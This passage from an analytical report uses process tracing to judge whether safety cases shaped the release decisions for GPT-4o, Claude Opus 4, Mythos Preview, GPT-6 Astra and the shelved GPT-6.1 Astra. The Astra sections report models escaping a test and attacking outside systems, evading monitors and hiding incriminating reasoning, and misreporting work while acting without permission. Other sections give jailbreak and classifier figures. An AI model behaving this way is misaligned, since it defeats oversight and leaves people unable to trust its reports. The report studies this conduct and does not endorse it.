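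Two months later, the Washington Post published an article, reprinted by the Sun Journal, based partly on interviews with three people familiar with the testing. They said some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new testing procedure to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had also invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

| Date | Event |
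|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| March 2024 | Outside testers start work on early versions of GPT-4o |
| Spring 2024 | Leaders set a May launch date, OpenAI sends out the party invitations, and the safety team then tests for catastrophic risks |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o for text and images but holds back the new voice features |
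| June 2024 | OpenAI postpones the voice features by a month |
| July 2024 | The Washington Post reports the complaints about testing, and a small group of users gets the voice features |
| 8 August 2024 | OpenAI publishes the system card |

The four accounts predict different things about the May launch.

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Gating | Leaders keep a later date in reserve and wait for the scores before they commit |
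| Shaping | Something about the launch changes in response to a safety finding |
| Justification | Leaders commit to a date, and the safety team fits its tests into the time left |
| Common-source | Leaders see acceptable scores and launch, whatever anyone writes about them |

Gating and the common-source account are unusually hard to tell apart here because OpenAI's safety reasoning consisted largely of scores and a cut-off. A written argument could have added very little to the test results.

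The most useful witness is probably a representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* quotes this person as saying that the timing had been "squeezed" and that it was "just not the best way to do it". The statement is more believable because the representative was criticising the team's own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* quotes a harsher anonymous source: "We basically failed at the process." Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* reports OpenAI's reply that the launch had been stressful for its safety team but that the company had not cut corners.

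These articles all repeat the Washington Post's reporting, so a researcher should count them as one source, although the Post spoke to several people. Their accounts are good evidence that the launch date affected the testing, but they don't show that the test results couldn't have affected the launch. A week may have been long enough to find an alarming score, and none of the quoted staff said that leaders would have ignored one.

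According to its system card, OpenAI tested the model throughout training and did a final round before launch, and more than 100 outside testers worked on it from early March to late June. The single week of testing may therefore have been only the last part of a longer effort. However, the outside testing continued for about six weeks after the launch, and those later results can't have influenced the decision in May.

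In the card, GPT-4o scored low in three areas and borderline medium for persuasion. The framework allowed a release with those scores, so we would expect OpenAI to go ahead under all four accounts. OpenAI published the card twelve weeks after the launch and several weeks after the press criticism, so its publication is no evidence about the May decision.

A lawsuit later raised the same issue. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch to get ahead of a Google event on 14 May, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week. A complaint is only one side's account, and its one-week figure may well come from the same press reports. The claim about the moved date is more specific, and internal schedules could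 confirm or refute it.

| Finding | Account under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set a May date before the tests, and OpenAI launched in May | Shaping of the date | Fails a hoop test, unless the date moved within May |
| OpenAI sent party invitations before the tests | Justification | Passes a straw-in-the-wind test, because a company that expects good results also plans parties |
| The safety team had to hurry to meet the date | Justification | Passes a straw-in-the-wind test, because leaders might still have stopped after a bad score |
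| The scores allowed a release | Gating | Passes an easy hoop test |
| OpenAI held back the voice features, then postponed them | Shaping of the scope | Passes a straw-in-the-wind test |

The decisions about GPT-4o's voice features are the best candidates for influence by a safety case. When OpenAI launched the model, it said that the audio features posed new risks and needed more safety work. In June it delayed the features, partly to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse some content. But OpenAI also needed to prepare its computer systems for millions of users, and it could have held the features back at launch and delayed them in June without a written safety argument. Shaping and the common-source account fit these events about equally well.

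The safety assessment very likely did not set the date of the May launch. The hurried testing fits the justification account best, but the evidence is too weak to say whether a bad score would have stopped the launch. The most useful unpublished document would be the launch plan from the day before the final tests began. Evidence of gating would include a reserve date or the name of someone who could call off the launch. The justification account would be much stronger if the plan had leaders announcing the model on 13 May regardless of the scores.

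### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Each level in its safety framework at the time was a set of protections, and a model needed the stricter set unless Anthropic could show that the model was far enough below a danger threshold. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

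Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had reached this threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company could not rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tests related to these weapons, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic was still investigating at launch, and the paper says the company might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary.

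| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic publishes a note on its planned ASL-3 safeguards |
| January 2025 | Anthropic researchers publish a paper on classifiers, AI models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its ordinary protections, then decides to give its next top model stricter ones |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define tests for each safety level in advance |
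| Early May 2025 | Anthropic is still finishing the safeguards |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the ASL-3 security standard |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, with ordinary protections |

| Account | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Gating | Anthropic holds back the model until the safeguards meet the standard |
| Shaping | The model gets safeguards it would otherwise have lacked |
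| Justification | Anthropic chooses a date, then adjusts the standard to fit the safeguards it can finish in time |
| Common-source | Test results lead to the safeguards, and the policy and the written argument add nothing |

#### The safeguards

The classifiers, the most important new safeguard, block a narrow range of content, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also set up slower but more powerful monitoring of past conversations, and paid people who reported a "universal jailbreak", a way past the protections that works for most questions on a subject. It added more than 100 controls against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

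Anthropic had been planning these safeguards for at least seven months, so it did not invent them in May to defend the launch. It had also decided to use them on its next top model before it knew whether that model would need them. That counts somewhat against the common-source account, because leaders were not just reacting to bad results for Opus 4. But they had seen 3.7 Sonnet improve on tasks related to biological weapons and may have reacted to that.

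The clearest evidence that the policy itself made a difference comes from Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on carrying it out and later led its rewriting. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that the company became better at resisting jailbreaks than it would have been without this policy or one very like it. He says researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of the policy, which also helped to coordinate the many departments needed to make them work in a commercial product. For instance, engineers had to build the classifiers into customer-facing systems, other staff had to judge exemption requests, and outside companies offering Claude had to run the same filters.

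Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion because he helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he was writing nine months after the release. But he describes how the policy changed people's work in enough detail to be checked, and he admits he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Anthropic made the same claim about the classifiers on the same day, when it announced the rewritten policy, but this adds little evidence because the two statements are hardly independent.

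The influence seems to have come from the requirement to meet ASL-3 rather than from the document arguing that Anthropic had met it. That document, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), includes tests of a nearly finished version of classifiers that Anthropic had been developing for months. The report could still have affected the final approval. Anthropic published a redacted version and has a fuller internal one.

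Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day without the ASL-3 protections, because the model's test results had improved less. This suggests that Anthropic did not add stricter safeguards simply to advertise its caution. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Anthropic had already decided to apply those safeguards to its most advanced model.

Commercial concerns also affected the safeguards. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier set of classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past them on all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more. The classifiers Anthropic deployed were smaller and aimed to block fewer harmless questions. Anthropic acknowledges that this might make them less robust, although the nearly finished version did better than an earlier one on a set of known attacks (98.3% against 93.1%).

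#### Did the release wait?

No public evidence shows that Anthropic delayed Opus 4 to finish the safeguards. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, who was interviewed in May while the work was still under way. "We really don't want to impact customers," he said. "We're trying to be proactively prepared." Anthropic argues that its policy gives it a financial reason to build safeguards early, because it would lose customers if it couldn't release new models.

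If that incentive works, a company that would have delayed a release until its safeguards were ready never has to. A researcher can therefore infer almost nothing from the lack of a delay about whether the release depended on the safeguards. The researcher would need to know what Anthropic's leaders planned to do if the classifiers had failed their last tests, and Anthropic hasn't published that.

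How hard the standard was to meet also matters. The policy required Anthropic to make the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic accepts that this phrase has several reasonable interpretations. It took the phrase to mean that it had to identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. It expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on no more than about 10–20% of days. Someone with a stricter interpretation could have called that a failure. The interpretation and the argument that Anthropic had satisfied it appear in the same document, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic chose the interpretation before or after it knew what the classifiers could do.

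#### The revision of 14 May

The ASL-3 security standard covers the protection of Anthropic's model weights from theft, including theft by employees. Before 14 May, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from the threats it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. The revised standard excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who had continuing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access.

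Anthropic said that stopping these people was not necessary at this level because the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal the weights. The standard also applied to models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic argued that the main danger from those models was sabotage by the AI inside the company, which doesn't usually depend on theft.

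Critics thought Anthropic had lowered the standard because the company was about to fail to meet it. They pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees could request access, and that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic had concluded before 14 May that it couldn't rule out ASL-3, it might have been breaking its own policy until the revision, though the critics acknowledged that it might have complied through temporary measures.

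Karnofsky's account partly supports both sides. He recalls that some staff believed the company was trying to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought the goal was lower. The revision may therefore have settled a real disagreement about what the standard meant. But he also calls the higher goal "unrealistic" in the time the company ended up having. That reason fits the justification account, although he doesn't say it prompted the revision.

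The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Anthropic revised its policy three times in the 20 months between first publishing it and releasing Opus 4. If it had picked those dates at random, there would have been about a 4% chance of a revision in the eight days before the release. But a company is likely to check the wording of a standard just before applying it for the first time, so an honest clarification would probably have come around the same time. The timing is therefore much stronger evidence against coincidence than it is for either the critics' explanation or the company's.

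The March revision raises a similar suspicion. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, but it dropped this promise seven weeks before the release, saying that keeping it would add unnecessary complexity. It still had to conclude that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up. According to GovAI, Anthropic later argued that its old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold, because the consequences could include very costly safeguards or a pause. The ASL-3 safeguards were nearly ready, so using them took fairly little extra work. Anthropic's choice to use them is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if it had needed protections it didn't have.

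| Finding | Account under test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for the safeguards began at least seven months before release | Justification, if Anthropic invented the safeguards to defend the launch | Fails a hoop test |
| Anthropic chose stricter safeguards before it knew whether Opus 4 needed them | Common-source | Fails a straw-in-the-wind test, because earlier results had already worried leaders |
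| Karnofsky credits the policy with the improved resistance to jailbreaks | Shaping | Passes a smoking-gun test, though a weaker one than a message from the time would provide |
| The safeguards were running on release day | Gating | Passes an easy hoop test |
| Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before release | Justification of the security standard | Passes a straw-in-the-wind test |
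| Karnofsky calls the higher security goal unrealistic in the time available | Justification of the security standard | Passes a stronger straw-in-the-wind test |

Overall, shaping fits the facts best. Anthropic would probably have released a model like Opus 4 in 2025 under any policy, but the policy very likely gave Opus 4 stronger protection against misuse. The change to the security standard is slightly more likely than not to be a case of justification, though one new document could easily reverse that judgment. There isn't enough evidence to say whether the release was gated.

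Even if the critics are right about the revision, leaders apparently took the standard seriously enough to change it rather than ignore it and hope nobody noticed. In that case the policy did constrain the company, but leaders could loosen it when it became inconvenient.

Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy, so the most useful document for settling the case would be the proposal it received for the 14 May revision. If the proposal's stated reason for excluding sophisticated insiders was that the company could not guard against them before the launch, that would be near-conclusive evidence of justification. A version from the previous winter that gave the published reasons and didn't mention a launch would make the company's explanation much more convincing.

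## What does the public record show about AI releases that were restricted or cancelled?

A company that cancels a launch gives up expected sales, so a cancellation is strong evidence against the justification account. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 were both released to the public, so neither provides this kind of evidence.

A costly decision shows that leaders had a serious reason, but not what it was. For example, if companies limit access in 30% of launches where the safety argument has a gap and in 3% of launches where there is no obstacle, a limited launch is ten times as likely with a gap as with no obstacle. But if companies that are short of computer chips also limit access in 30% of their launches, a limited launch doesn't help tell a gap from a shortage. Limiting access may also cost less than it seems to, because a company that can't serve everyone loses little by turning customers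 away.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Security incident | The change follows the incident and also affects models with good test results | Incident logs and orders to pause work |
| Limited computing capacity | Access widens when new machines arrive, whatever the state of the safeguards | Capacity forecasts and waiting lists |
| Legal exposure | Lawyers propose the change, and its terms follow a legal duty | Court filings and reports to regulators |
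| Government pressure | Officials contact the company before it decides | Calendars and letters |
| Product quality | The company would hold back a harmless model with the same faults | Feedback from customer trials |
| Publicity | Leaders plan the announcement along with the decision, which costs them little | Drafts by the communications team |

If the safety argument itself led the company to restrict the release, the restriction should match a particular gap in the argument and end once the safety team closes that gap.

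### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 2 April, so that is the version to check for a rule requiring the restriction. Such a rule would give both the gating and shaping accounts an obvious mechanism. Without one, a researcher has to explain why Anthropic went further than its policy required.

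In the policy, Anthropic lists four capabilities that call for extra protection: helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, helping expert teams make new and far deadlier ones, having the opportunity to carry out high-stakes sabotage, and automating the work of top research teams. Cyberattacks have no threshold of their own. For each capability, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Its own plans include filters, monitoring, security research and published Risk Reports. None of these plans calls for offering a model only to selected customers.

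If Anthropic was worried that customers would use the model to break into computer systems, these thresholds did not require it to limit access. The policy called for stronger filters if the concern was weapons. It also contains commitments that apply only when Anthropic is confident that its competitors are doing the same, so they would not apply if Anthropic acted ahead of its competitors.

A safety assessment could still have influenced the decision. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic promises to weigh the risks of releasing a model against the benefits, and executives who did that honestly might restrict a model that had crossed no threshold. A voluntary restriction is in one way better evidence of influence than a compulsory one, because compliance alone can't explain it. But it is also easier to explain by other motives, since large models are expensive to run and a model can seem more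 impressive when few people are allowed to use it.

The list of customers could help to separate these explanations. Choosing organisations that maintain widely used software would fit a concern about cyberattacks, while choosing whoever paid most would fit a shortage of capacity. Anthropic's thresholds probably didn't force the restriction, but a written assessment may still have persuaded someone to impose it. The most useful documents would be the earliest internal proposal to limit access and the capacity forecast from the same week.

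### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the cyber threshold that Anthropic's policy lacks. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

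| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test and attacked another company's systems |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it can't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces this and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run |
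| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical and says its safeguards are good enough for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI starts releasing Astra and publishes the system card |

If the safety case gated Astra's release, OpenAI would have held the release until the safeguards passed. If it shaped the release, at least one of the release conditions would reflect the danger of cyberattacks. Under the justification account, OpenAI would have moved the threshold, or the standard for the safeguards, to suit a launch date. Under the common-source account, the test results alone would explain the restrictions.

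Outsiders rarely learn of a company's concerns about a model before its release. OpenAI published its concern 27 days before this model's release, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), so it can't have invented the concern afterward. The same post mentions tests to make the safeguards suitable for "a deployment of these capabilities", which suggests that leaders still expected to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) also reported that OpenAI would eventually release it. Axios described the delay as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

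Much of the press coverage is weaker confirmation than it seems. The first report of the slowdown, *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), relayed what OpenAI told Axios. It confirms when OpenAI made the claim, but not that engineers stopped work.

#### The incident and the finding

The July incident and the August finding both gave OpenAI a reason to slow down, but they explain different measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the two-week training pause to the July incident, which did not involve Astra. After the incident, OpenAI also stopped running its leading models on research tasks where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

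The finding about Astra came later and explains fewer of the changes. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra and other cyber work. After determining that the model might be Critical, it also extended live monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. A researcher who treats the whole slowdown as one event would attribute the training pause to the framework, although OpenAI attributes it to the incident.

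The incident probably mattered more to the company's general caution. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) describes emails, seen by the reporters, in which two employees warned executives months before the incident that the company wasn't adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. A similar warning therefore changed nothing before the incident. But the employees did not have a formal finding that a model might be Critical, so the comparison doesn't show that the framework had no influence.

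#### The conditions of the release

OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. This is better evidence of a safety motive than a general limit on customers, because a shortage of chips would not explain why OpenAI restricted one kind of work. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the model went first to a limited set of organisations. This is weaker evidence, because a company that was short of capacity would do the same.

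It is harder to say whether the written reasoning added anything to the test results. *Path to Astra* comes fairly close to a safety case. OpenAI claims that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. It divides the danger into criminals misusing the model and the model itself taking unauthorised actions, and describes safeguards and tests for each. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI gives no figure for the remaining risk and doesn't specify what score would have been too low.

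High scores on hacking tests would be enough to make leaders restrict hacking, regardless of what anyone wrote. The division into two dangers might instead explain OpenAI's decision to monitor customers' use of Astra for unauthorised actions by the model, but the July incident could also have prompted that decision. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that its experience of using Astra internally shaped the safeguards for release, but it does not say that a document did.

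#### Did OpenAI move the standard?

OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules in August, while Astra's release was pending, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). That is a reason to check whether OpenAI made the kind of change Anthropic made shortly before releasing Opus 4. OpenAI's posts of 7 August and 1 September give the same two conditions for Critical, so it didn't redefine the threshold between those dates. It placed Astra above that threshold. OpenAI had more freedom to adjust the standard for the safeguards, because "sufficiently minimize" has no obvious cut-off.

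OpenAI also published results that didn't help its argument. In *Safety overview* (2026), released on launch day, it reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. Those monitors were among the safeguards for the release. On the simplest version of the gating account, OpenAI should have waited to fix the problem, while on the justification account it had a reason to leave the result out. OpenAI released the model and published the result, arguing that the evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring and that Astra broke security rules less often overall.

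The UK's AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. This raises doubts about OpenAI's claim that Astra was better at staying within its instructions. To learn anything about the release decision from this result, a researcher would need to know whether OpenAI had it before 3 September and what the company's leaders did with it.

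OpenAI reported that in tests modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. On 9 September, after the launch, it expanded the system card to explain how these tests related to Astra's training and why a lack of observed failures doesn't prove that a model is reliable. Leaders may have understood those limits before they approved the release, but the expanded card isn't evidence that they did.

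#### Publicity, law and a verdict

OpenAI's rivalry with Anthropic is another possible motive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced its training pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. This could explain why OpenAI publicised the pause, but the measures seem to have been burdensome. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered, and said that tighter security had significantly delayed research. An auditor could check both claims against computing records.

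Legal exposure is harder to separate from the framework's influence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company manages risks under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. After OpenAI said publicly that Astra might be Critical, it might have faced legal trouble if it ignored its own rules. The framework may therefore have affected the release partly because the law gave the company a reason to follow it.

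Shaping fits this case best if we count the influence of the standing framework as well as the argument OpenAI wrote for Astra. The finding under the framework very likely changed how OpenAI developed the model and who could use its cyber capabilities. It probably also delayed the launch, but *Path to Astra* gives no earlier launch date, so outsiders can't tell by how much. A launch schedule from the first days of August would show the length of the delay. If it also included the plan for what to do if the safeguards failed their tests, it could show whether the release was gated.

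### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, it said it had shelved the release because the model didn't meet its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. However, it was less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain called this a trade-off and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

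The cancellation rules out the usual explanation, that the company used safety arguments to justify a release it had already decided on, but a company can also invent a reason for a cancellation. OpenAI might have decided that the model would sell badly, then described its faults as safety problems because that sounded more responsible.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave some support to this possibility in a CNBC interview. According to the blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman put the decision in the "normal course" of business and said the model would not have been good for users. This is compatible with the safety explanation, because an agent that misreports its work is both dangerous and unwanted by customers. In November OpenAI repeated the safety explanation, citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when it needed more time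 to meet its standards.

| Rival explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Security incident | Days earlier, OpenAI had paused work on its most capable models after an agent got past internet restrictions | OpenAI said that the incident involved a different model, and Jain cited tests of GPT-6.1 Astra itself |
| Limited capacity | Running a new model for many users takes a lot of computing | OpenAI planned more training from the same base model, which also takes computing |
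| Legal or government pressure | Florida's attorney general publicised a request for a court order against OpenAI on the same day | OpenAI's stated faults don't match the request, which was about ChatGPT as a whole |
| Product quality | Altman said the model would not have been good for users | The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks |
| Publicity | The announcement came a day before OpenAI's developer conference | Telling customers that a new model is more deceptive than the old one is poor advertising |

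The test results explain the decision better than any of these alternatives, though product quality explains it almost as well. Fear of another incident could also have made leaders less willing to accept results they would have tolerated in June, in which case both the fear and the results contributed to the decision. OpenAI's statement that a different model was involved doesn't rule this out.

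All the evidence comes from one company. Rai, Mint and Digital Trends relied on the same Wall Street Journal report, so they count as one source, and Altman's interview adds only a second person from the same company. None of the sources for the two faults is an outside tester. Jain is probably a better witness than Altman, because employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Altman was not closely involved in security, although he might have paid more attention to a release decision.

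A researcher should also check which versions of the tests OpenAI used. On 22 September, six days before the announcement, OpenAI noted in the GPT-6 Astra card that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and added that model's results on the new versions. If GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on the same versions, the model had regressed. But if leaders compared results from different versions, changes to the tests could explain part of the difference.

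#### How costly was the cancellation?

Cancelling GPT-6.1 probably hurt OpenAI less than it sounds. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a new flagship to sell, and it planned to build future GPT-6 models on the same base. Even without GPT-6.1, it had something new to offer in "dots", always-on agents that ran on the existing model. It described them in an appendix added to the GPT-6 Astra card on the day of its developer conference.

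The decision put the developer at a competitive disadvantage. Zvi argued that it left Anthropic in a strong position with its latest model, Opus 5.5. Leaders who accept that disadvantage probably believe the test results, but we can't assume they would cancel a flagship model after a year without a major release.

#### Was there a safety case?

Jain and Altman talked about the model's behaviour, and the press reports cite internal tests. Neither the reports nor the quoted statements mention a written safety case. OpenAI staff may have written one, or at least a recommendation for the Safety Advisory Group. But outsiders have less evidence than they would after a release, because a cancelled model usually gets no system card.

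The common-source account fits best. Bad test results very likely led to the cancellation, and there is no public evidence that a written argument also influenced it.

An internal review could overturn this conclusion if it showed that executives had been ready to accept the test scores until somebody explained why the faults were dangerous together. An agent that exceeds its instructions is harder to catch if it also misreports what it did, so a model with both faults is worse than either score alone would suggest. If executives first read that reasoning in a written assessment and cancelled the release because of it, the assessment influenced the decision beyond what the test results did.

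Knowing when OpenAI set "the bar" would also help. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the company had already introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before broader internal use. If it had set a similar pass mark for public release before testing GPT-6.1 Astra, that would suggest a rule stopped the release. Otherwise, leaders may have looked at the results and used their judgment.

The public statements don't show who had the final say. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says the board's Safety and Security Committee supposedly has the power to halt a release. Minutes showing that the committee used this power, or that executives expected it to, would suggest that the decision was made by someone other than the two people who explained it publicly.

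### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation, ideally good enough to count as a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines cover only this training, not internal use or public release. They therefore can't show that a safety case led to that day's cancellation. OpenAI was also still working on a framework to formalize the practices.

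The proposal would still produce much better evidence of influence than a system card does. 卜 describes the planned procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes its safety case, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent that includes a separate risk assessment. The training team must respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can stop the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause every affected run.

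These steps closely match the links an investigator looks for in process tracing. The dissent would record a challenge, the team's response would show what changed, and a veto would identify the person who acted on the argument. A pause after a safety case failed would be even more informative, because it would be hard to explain under the justification account. Oversight bodies would have access to the safety cases, and auditors would see enough to check them.

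Zvi thought full adoption would be a great improvement but doubted it would amount to an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Because the proposal gives all the vetoes to one level of management, he also wanted the board and technical staff to have them. If three senior colleagues are under pressure from the same launch date, they may all be reluctant to use a veto. If none of them did, it would be unclear whether the safety case had convinced them or they had felt unable to object.

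Pressure of this kind may be common. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and wrote in October that it moved from launch to launch too quickly to take enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson would be unusually useful to interview because he could say whether any of those 12 reports, while still in draft, changed a launch.

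By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as something it had introduced. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when OpenAI brought in outside assessors that month, it said their first assessments would cover training and internal use, "complementing our safety cases". A stopped training run may therefore be the best early test of whether safety cases influence decisions. A researcher could ask for the dissent, the team's response and the date of the veto.

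## What can such a reconstruction not settle?

A researcher with the dissent, the team's response and the date of the veto would have better evidence than the public has about any of the releases discussed so far. A few doubts would remain because of gaps in the record. Others would remain even if Harrow handed over every file, because influence depends on what would have happened otherwise, which no file can show.

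### Two sufficient reasons for one delay

In one version of the story, Harrow's reviewers reject the safety case on 20 March and leaders postpone the launch until May. The same day, the company learns that the servers it needs won't arrive until May. The leaders read the case and acted on it, but the server shortage would have forced them to postpone the launch anyway. The rejection would also have been enough to delay the launch if the servers had been available. If a researcher asks what would have happened without each cause in turn, neither seems to have caused the delay.

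If leaders acted on the safety case but the launch would have slipped anyway, more documents can't settle whether the case influenced the delay, because the answer depends on how influence is defined. The researcher can report both facts. The details of the release may also separate the causes. A shortage of servers doesn't explain why Harrow added identity checks in May, so the case may have influenced the checks even if it didn't change the date.

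Equifinality, the possibility that different causes lead to the same outcome, is a milder problem. A server shortage might delay one model and a safety argument the next, so the researcher has to trace each release separately because the explanation for one delay may not apply to another.

Causes can also coincide because of how organisations choose people. The political scientist Alan Jacobs discusses this in a chapter of *Process Tracing* (2015), edited by Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel. People who delegate decisions tend to pick someone who shares their goals, so that person's beliefs and incentives usually favour the same decision. If Harrow's chief executive appoints a head of safety with the same appetite for risk, the safety case will usually support the release the chief executive already wants.

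Jacobs looks for a stage at which the two motives would have led to different choices. In 1925 British ministers chose to pay state pensions out of each year's taxes instead of building up a fund. This kept costs low in the short term, which suited politicians who wanted votes. Civil servants favoured it because they didn't trust politicians to leave a large fund alone. The archives show that ministers had first proposed a fund, and that the idea disappeared after a committee of civil servants rejected it. Ministers had the strongest electoral motive but had proposed the less popular option, so the civil servants' distrust explains the outcome better.

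A researcher could look for the same pattern at Harrow. If the operations team had proposed a wide launch despite its shortage of servers, and that option was dropped after the safety team objected, the shortage would be a poor explanation for the narrow release.

### Problems that teams fix in advance

A review that has never blocked a release may be completely useless, or it may be very influential because engineers fix every problem beforehand. Evidence of proposals that nobody made is even harder to find. If product managers never suggest anonymous access because they expect to lose the argument, the files will contain no rejected proposal. Conversely, the safety team might leave out an objection that it expects leaders to overrule.

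The most useful evidence comes from a change in the rules. If Harrow started requiring safety cases in a particular year, a researcher can compare the safeguards that engineers built before and after the announcement. If only some models need a safety case, the researcher can compare them with similar models that don't. Something else, such as a security incident, may have happened at the same time, so the researcher would also want messages in which engineers explain why they started the work. Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic's policy made researchers prioritise the classifiers is the closest public example, although he wrote it after the release.

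Developers could preserve more of this evidence by asking each team to keep a dated list of the options it considered and dropped. Even then, people may leave out ideas they dismissed without discussion.

### Decisions without a single date

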